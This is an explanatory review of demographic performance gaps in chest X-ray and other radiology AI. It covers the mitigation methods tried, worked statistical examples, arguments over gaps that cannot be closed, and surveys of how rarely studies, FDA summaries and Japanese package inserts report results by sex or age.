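Hiding age seems to work less well when age and disease are closely linked. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) tested several methods while increasing the age shift in the data. With adversarial training on MIMIC-CXR, a measure of how much the results depended on age rose from 22% to 32%, about the average for ordinary training. Just Train Twice lowered AUROC by 0.028 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.036 on CheXpert. The paper's own method, which is meant to break the link between a patient's age and how hard the image is to classify, lowered it by at most 0.003.

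Another approach is to edit the X-ray itself. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) altered NIH images to make the patient's sex harder to recognise. At a moderate setting, a separate network could still identify sex with an AUROC of about 0.80, and the average AUROC for the findings stayed within 0.05 of the result on unedited images. They consider this drop acceptable, but a drop of 0.05 would be as large as most of the sex gaps the method is meant to close.

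Careful ordinary training may do as well as many of these methods. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, searched for good training settings before comparing methods on seven image collections, two of them medical. Many of the methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary network. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, improved fairness more consistently without lowering performance. They measured gaps in accuracy, which depends on prevalence, and only one of the medical comparisons was by age. Still, the result fits the Alzheimer's study, where better data preparation and training settings shrank a sex gap. The result also suggests that some published improvements come from comparison with a poorly trained network.

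### A pneumonia detector before and after

Haupt and colleagues tried to close the sex gap in their pneumonia detector by combining balanced sampling with adversarial training. Each training batch had equal numbers of women and men with and without pneumonia.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
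| False alarms among 250 disease-free images | 73 | 69 | 55 | 63 |

The AUROC gap narrowed from 0.045 to 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.069), mostly because the women's AUROC rose. The difference in false alarms between the sexes shrank from 18 to 6, but two thirds of that change came from additional false alarms for men. The sensitivity gap widened from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points because nearly all the newly detected cases were in men. The researchers chose a new threshold for the retrained model, 0.425 instead of 0.462, so the changes in error rates don't come only from how the model ranks patients.

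Haupt and colleagues also tested the two methods separately. Balanced sampling alone left an AUROC gap of 0.027, and adversarial training alone left a gap of 0.003. They conclude that the training data, which were 57% male, probably made the original gap worse. That is plausible, but balancing the batches also removed any link between sex and pneumonia in training, so it tested two explanations at once. The combination also left a larger gap than adversarial training alone, which is odd if each method removes a separate cause.

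Chance could account for some of these differences. The combined method narrowed the gap by 0.019, and a rough calculation from the published interval for the overall AUROC puts the standard error of that change at about 0.01. The improvement is therefore close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce, even before allowing for differences between hospitals.

### Synthetic X-rays

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built RoentGen-v2, which generates X-ray images from a written description of a patient's age, sex, race and X-ray findings. They used it to make 565,154 synthetic images. They trained one network on the synthetic images and then on about 66,000 real MIMIC-CXR images, and trained a comparison network on the real images only. The gap in the table is the highest AUROC minus the lowest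 among eight groups defined by sex and age.

| Test images | AUROC, real only | AUROC, synthetic first | Gap, real only | Gap, synthetic first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.798 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.781 | 0.295 | 0.315 |

AUROC rose in all eight groups in every collection, so no gap narrowed because a group got worse. The gap shrank in three collections and grew in PadChest, where the groups that already had higher AUROCs must have gained more. In MIMIC-CXR, the change in the gap was small compared with its confidence intervals.

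These results are better evidence that the method works than of why it works. The generator made versions of each report for both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups but kept the patient's age within five years of the original, so the synthetic images were balanced by sex and race but not by age. The network also had about nine times as many training images as the network it was compared with. The larger training set, rather than better balance, may explain much of the improvement. Training on a synthetic set of the same size with the original mix of patients would test this.

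Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report far larger reductions. As they raised the synthetic share of the training data from 0 to 100%, one network's sex gap fell from 0.030 to 0.003 and its age gap from 0.058 to 0.008. These figures need caution because the paper's main fairness table labels its AUROCs as results for "demographic classification", which would mean recognising the patient's group rather than the disease. The network's AUROC in this experiment, 0.911 to 0.932, is also well above the 0.79 to 0.86 that the same type of network achieved for disease on real test images.

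### Heart failure in patients aged 65 to 80

In heart failure, the heart either pumps too weakly (HFrEF) or fills poorly (HFpEF), and the treatments differ. Doctors normally tell the two apart with an ultrasound scan (an echocardiogram). Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a DenseNet-121 could distinguish them using MIMIC-CXR images in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*. They next tried data augmentation, then averaged the image score with one based on patients' age, sex, race and other illnesses.

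| Age | X-ray only | With augmentation | With clinical data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 65 | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.849 |
| 65 to 80 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.656 |
| Over 80 | 0.594 | 0.654 | 0.769 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.193 |

Adding clinical data to the X-ray raised AUROC for every age group but widened the gap between them. Judging the model by that gap alone would lead to rejecting the version with the higher AUROC in every age group. The sex gap narrowed from 0.018 with the X-ray alone to 0.006 with clinical data.

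The age groups are small, with 109 test patients up to 65 and 124 aged 65 to 80. The 95% confidence interval for the X-ray model's AUROC is 0.63 to 0.82 in the first group and 0.45 to 0.66 in the second. With three groups of this size and no true differences, the highest AUROC would exceed the lowest by more than about 0.17 in 5% of test sets, so the measured gap of 0.174 is barely significant at the 5% level. The diagnoses also came from hospital billing codes instead of echocardiograms, and the codes may be wrong more often at some ages.

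Repeating images from the smaller patient groups did not remove the gaps. Shu and colleagues take this as a sign that imbalance is not the whole cause. The low AUROCs for older patients could mean that their X-rays contain less usable information, but this experiment can't distinguish that from the effect of wrong codes.

### If part of the gap cannot be closed

People who work on fairness disagree about whether the remaining gap would be unfair if the X-rays of patients aged 65 to 80 turn out to contain less information about the type of heart failure.

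In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should perform equally well on all patient groups because no evidence shows that any group's chest X-rays are harder to classify. In support, they compared the readings of eight radiologists. The share of radiologists who disagreed with the majority was 9.6% for women and 9.3% for men, and 10.0% for older patients and 8.8% for younger ones. This is some evidence that women's images are no harder to classify, but radiologists can agree and still be wrong, for example if all eight miss the same faint pneumonia.

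*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* argues instead that "not all gaps need to be corrected". If disease is harder to detect in older patients, forcing equality could leave everyone worse off. The researchers prefer a model that can't be improved for one group without getting worse for another, and they see advantages in judging models by how well they perform for the worst-off group. One practical reason is that anyone with the best model for that group can equalize performance by degrading the results for the others, but turning an equal model into the best one for the worst-off group is much harder.

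*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's discussion of the levelling-down objection to equality, which holds that reducing inequality is no improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. The work suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. Tan and colleagues use a similar baseline when they require that no group do worse than under ordinary training. *OxEnsemble* favours setting a minimum level of performance that a model must reach in every group.

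The heart failure model shows why a minimum AUROC is needed as well as a baseline. Augmentation raised AUROC in every age group, but at 0.574 the model is still close to guessing for patients aged 65 to 80. It would be of almost no use to them, even if the gap is unavoidable.

Failing to close a gap doesn't prove that nobody can close it, and a developer who calls a gap biological has less reason to keep trying. The synthetic X-rays raised AUROC in every group, so the networks trained only on real images had not reached the best attainable performance for any group. To show that a gap is irreducible, researchers need separate evidence, such as radiologists also finding the disease harder to see in that group when another test has confirmed the diagnosis.

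Even if nobody can close a gap, the hospital can still choose how to use the classifier, and patients in the worse-off group have their clearest claim here. The hospital could give them another test, which for heart failure would be an echocardiogram, although many hospitals have too few machines and trained staff. A radiologist could also read their images without relying on the classifier, but this helps only if radiologists do better than the classifier on that group.

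The hospital could also lower the threshold for the group with the lower AUROC. In the example with AUROCs of 0.90 for men and 0.85 for women, the classifier finds 83% of men's cases at a false positive rate of 20%. To find the same share of women's cases, it would need a false positive rate of 31%. The AUROC gap would remain, but women would have more false alarms, which someone would have to check, instead of more missed disease.

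At the very least, doctors need to know how likely a patient with a negative result is to have the disease. If 10% of patients have the disease and the false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, that chance is 2.3% for a man and 3.6% for a woman. A warning with those two figures would be more useful to a doctor than the AUROC gap.

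## Surveys of what developers and regulators report

Most published tests of commercial radiology AI state how many women and men took part, but only about one in seven gives results for each sex. Results by age are about as rare. Surveys of medical AI often cover the reporting of both patient numbers and results by group, and readers need to check which one a percentage refers to, because patient numbers alone can't reveal a gap in performance.

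### Published tests of commercial products

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) collected 545 published studies that tested 252 radiology products on patients. It appeared in June 2026, and in September an Osaka Metropolitan University press release about it, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), reported that demographic reporting for medical AI remains inadequate. The literature search was run in November 2024, so the findings do not cover studies published after that.

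Excluding 92 studies of a single sex, such as those on breast or prostate cancer, 453 studies could have compared women with men. Of these, 366 (81%) gave the number of patients of each sex, but only 62 (14%) gave results by sex.

For age, 79 of the 545 studies (14%) gave patient numbers for at least two age groups, and 67 (12%) gave results by age group. Only 40 did both. The other 27 that gave results by age left out the group sizes, so readers can't judge how much of a difference might be due to chance. The 14% is not comparable with the 81% for sex because it excludes studies that gave only their patients' average age.

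The press release describes all 545 studies as having demographic data, but only 392 gave patient numbers by sex, age or race. The word "bias" in its title is also misleading, because Walston and colleagues counted how often studies report results by group and did not measure whether any product works less well for one group than another.

They found no evidence that studies have become more likely to report results by group. The odds that a study did so rose by an estimated 4% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. A rise of 13% a year would more than triple the odds in a decade, so the data don't rule out a real improvement. Studies did become more likely to report the number of patients in each age group.

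Chest X-ray studies were the most likely to report results for at least one kind of patient group, with 24 of 79 doing so, compared with 21 of 215 for CT and 7 of 90 for MRI. The evidence is also concentrated on a few products. Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program, was the subject of 34 studies, 16 of which gave results by group. More than half of the products had only one study.

To show what an overall figure can hide, Walston and colleagues calculated the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

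lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients

With an overall sensitivity of 84% and women making up 47% of patients, the product's sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.47 = 66%. This is a lower limit, not an estimate, because it assumes that the product finds every case in men. The calculation should also use women's share of patients with the disease, rather than of all patients. If women were 47% of all patients but only 40% of those with the disease, the limit would be 60%.

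Collecting unpublished results from these studies might not be enough. Walston and colleagues judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets probably had too few patients to include the roughly 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex needed to compare the sexes. That many cases would only be enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95%. By the formula in their supplement, detecting a five-point difference would take about 560 cases of each sex.

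A large study can have the same problem. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women and gives results with confidence intervals for 29 groups, some defined by age. In 25 of those groups, fewer than 300 women had a positive diagnosis. The researchers found no notable differences between reading with AI and reading by humans alone in any group. But they compared the two within each age group, so the comparison would not show whether AI and human readers both miss more cancers at some ages.

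### FDA summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for most AI devices it authorises. According to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, only 4% of the summaries for 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021 gave the demographics of the people in the tests.

For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, 531 of them in radiology. The summaries gave performance by sex for 49 devices (7%) and by age for 37 (5%). The share of devices with results for any kind of patient group rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 on. The FDA made recommendations on transparency and bias in 2021, which may have contributed to the rise.

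It is unclear whether the rise continued. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 devices authorised in 2024, 125 of them in radiology. They found that 73 of the devices' summaries (43%) gave the patients' sex, but they did not count how many gave performance by sex or age.

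Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, report higher figures. Of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, 505 had a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 145 had information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups. These figures are harder to interpret because the information could be results for each group or only patient numbers.

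Some of the 145 devices probably report only the number of patients of each sex, not results by sex. Lin and colleagues had counted 49 devices with results by sex about a year earlier. For all 145 to have such results, nearly half of the roughly 210 devices added in that time would have had to include them, which seems unlikely.

The most recent survey, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), looked for clinical trials instead of reading summaries. It covered every AI device authorised up to December 2025, including 1,059 in radiology. It could link only 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those were radiology devices. Five of the trials had an analysis by sex and four had one by age.

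A manufacturer may have looked at results by sex and shared them with the FDA even if the published summary omits them. But a hospital choosing a product can't see unpublished data.

Even a summary with results by sex will rarely reveal an AUROC gap, because few summaries report AUROC. Lin and colleagues found any AUROC for only 43 of the 691 devices (6%), and a sensitivity for 166 (24%).

### Other surveys

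*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the package inserts of all 20 radiology AI products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. Package inserts are legally required documents that tell doctors how a product works and how well. None of the inserts gave the sex of the test patients or results by sex or age, and 16 described the patients only by the number of cases.

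Evaluations of eye imaging AI fall between Japan's inserts and the published radiology studies in how often they report patients' age and sex. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Study flags evidence gaps in AI eye imaging devices* covers 131 evaluations of products approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. About half of them gave the patients' age, and about half gave their sex.

OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices* reports that researchers found no information about the training or test data for 12 of 24 dementia devices.

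The table keeps patient numbers and results apart. A dash means that the survey gives no separate figure.

| Survey | Sample | Sex of patients stated | Age of patients stated | Results by sex | Results by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 published studies of radiology products | 81% | 14% (numbers by age group) | 14% | 12% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 FDA summaries, to July 2023 | – | – | 7% | 5% |
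| Almarie and colleagues | 168 FDA summaries, 2024 | 43% | – | – | – |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 20 Japanese package inserts | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moorfields Eye Hospital | 131 evaluations of eye-imaging products | 51% | 52% | – | – |

(Walston and colleagues' figures for sex leave out the single-sex studies. One Japanese insert, for a program that checks the hearts of unborn babies, gives the patients' age as "fetus", which the table ignores.)

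These surveys cover products on the market. Academic audits can also be hard to check, since most of those that Lotfinia and colleagues examined gave too little detail to test whether the gaps they reported could be due to chance.

### What the rules ask for

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device had no results by sex, this comparison alone will not produce any for the new one.

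In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that manufacturers check performance across patient groups, including groups defined by sex and age. FDA guidance is not binding. According to OPEN MINDS, guidance from 2025 also suggests that manufacturers either report demographic data or justify leaving them out.

The FDA can set binding conditions for a new type of device. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that when the FDA authorised DeepView, a system that examines burns, it required an analysis by subgroup and evidence on sensitivity and specificity.

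The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, and look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, they must also state the system's performance for specific groups of people in the instructions for use.

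These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest.

Separate guidelines apply to published studies. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. Under CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging first published in 2020, they should report the demographics of the patients in each part of the data and the precision of the accuracy estimates. CLAIM's original version has no separate item on results by patient group.

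None of these texts specifies a minimum group size, a measure of the gap, or the largest acceptable gap. A manufacturer could therefore report sensitivity for ten women and ten men, and a reader would have no official standard for judging whether the difference matters.

Regulators could apply an existing target for all patients to each group. For tuberculosis, Walston and colleagues cite a World Health Organization recommendation of about 90% sensitivity. Requiring 90% for women and for men separately would set the kind of minimum that *OxEnsemble* favours. Regulators would also need to set a matching limit on false positives, because a model can reach any sensitivity if its threshold is low enough.

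### One package insert, read closely

Some Japanese inserts give results by the maker of the X-ray machine or scanner. A reader can conclude little from these tables, and a table of results by sex would have the same weaknesses.

One insert is for a program from LPIXEL that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays. The test had 320 cases, 67 of which had nodules, for a total of 76 nodules. The program's overall sensitivity was 78.4%. The sensitivities and specificities in the table below come from the insert, as Kikuchi and colleagues reproduce it. The last two columns are calculated.

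| Maker of X-ray machine | Sensitivity | Specificity | Nodules found | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konica | 80.6% | 93.9% | 29 of 36 | 65% to 90% |
| Philips | 75.9% | 90.9% | 22 of 29 | 58% to 88% |
| Fujifilm | 77.8% | 97.6% | 7 of 9 | 45% to 94% |

The published results give no group sizes, but the percentages allow a good guess. Twenty-nine of 36 is 80.6%, 22 of 29 is 75.9% and 7 of 9 is 77.8%. Together they make 58 of 74, which is exactly the overall 78.4%. (That is two nodules short of 76, so the comparison may have left two out.)

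The three sensitivities in the table are within five points of each other. But if the guess is right, the Fujifilm figure is based on nine nodules, and the true sensitivity on those machines could be anywhere from 45% to 94%. The test can't show whether the program works equally well on all three makes.

A split by sex would have somewhat larger groups. With 37 nodules in women and 37 in men, the difference in sensitivity would have a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points, so only a very large gap would be detectable. Even such a gap could come from using the same threshold for both sexes.

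The insert does include AUROCs from a second test, in which 18 doctors read 320 cases with and without the program. With its help, their average AUROC rose from 0.709 to 0.769. It rose from 0.717 to 0.768 for radiologists and from 0.700 to 0.769 for non-specialists. The insert does not break these results down by patient sex, so a hospital cannot use it to check whether the program helps doctors equally with women's and men's X-rays.
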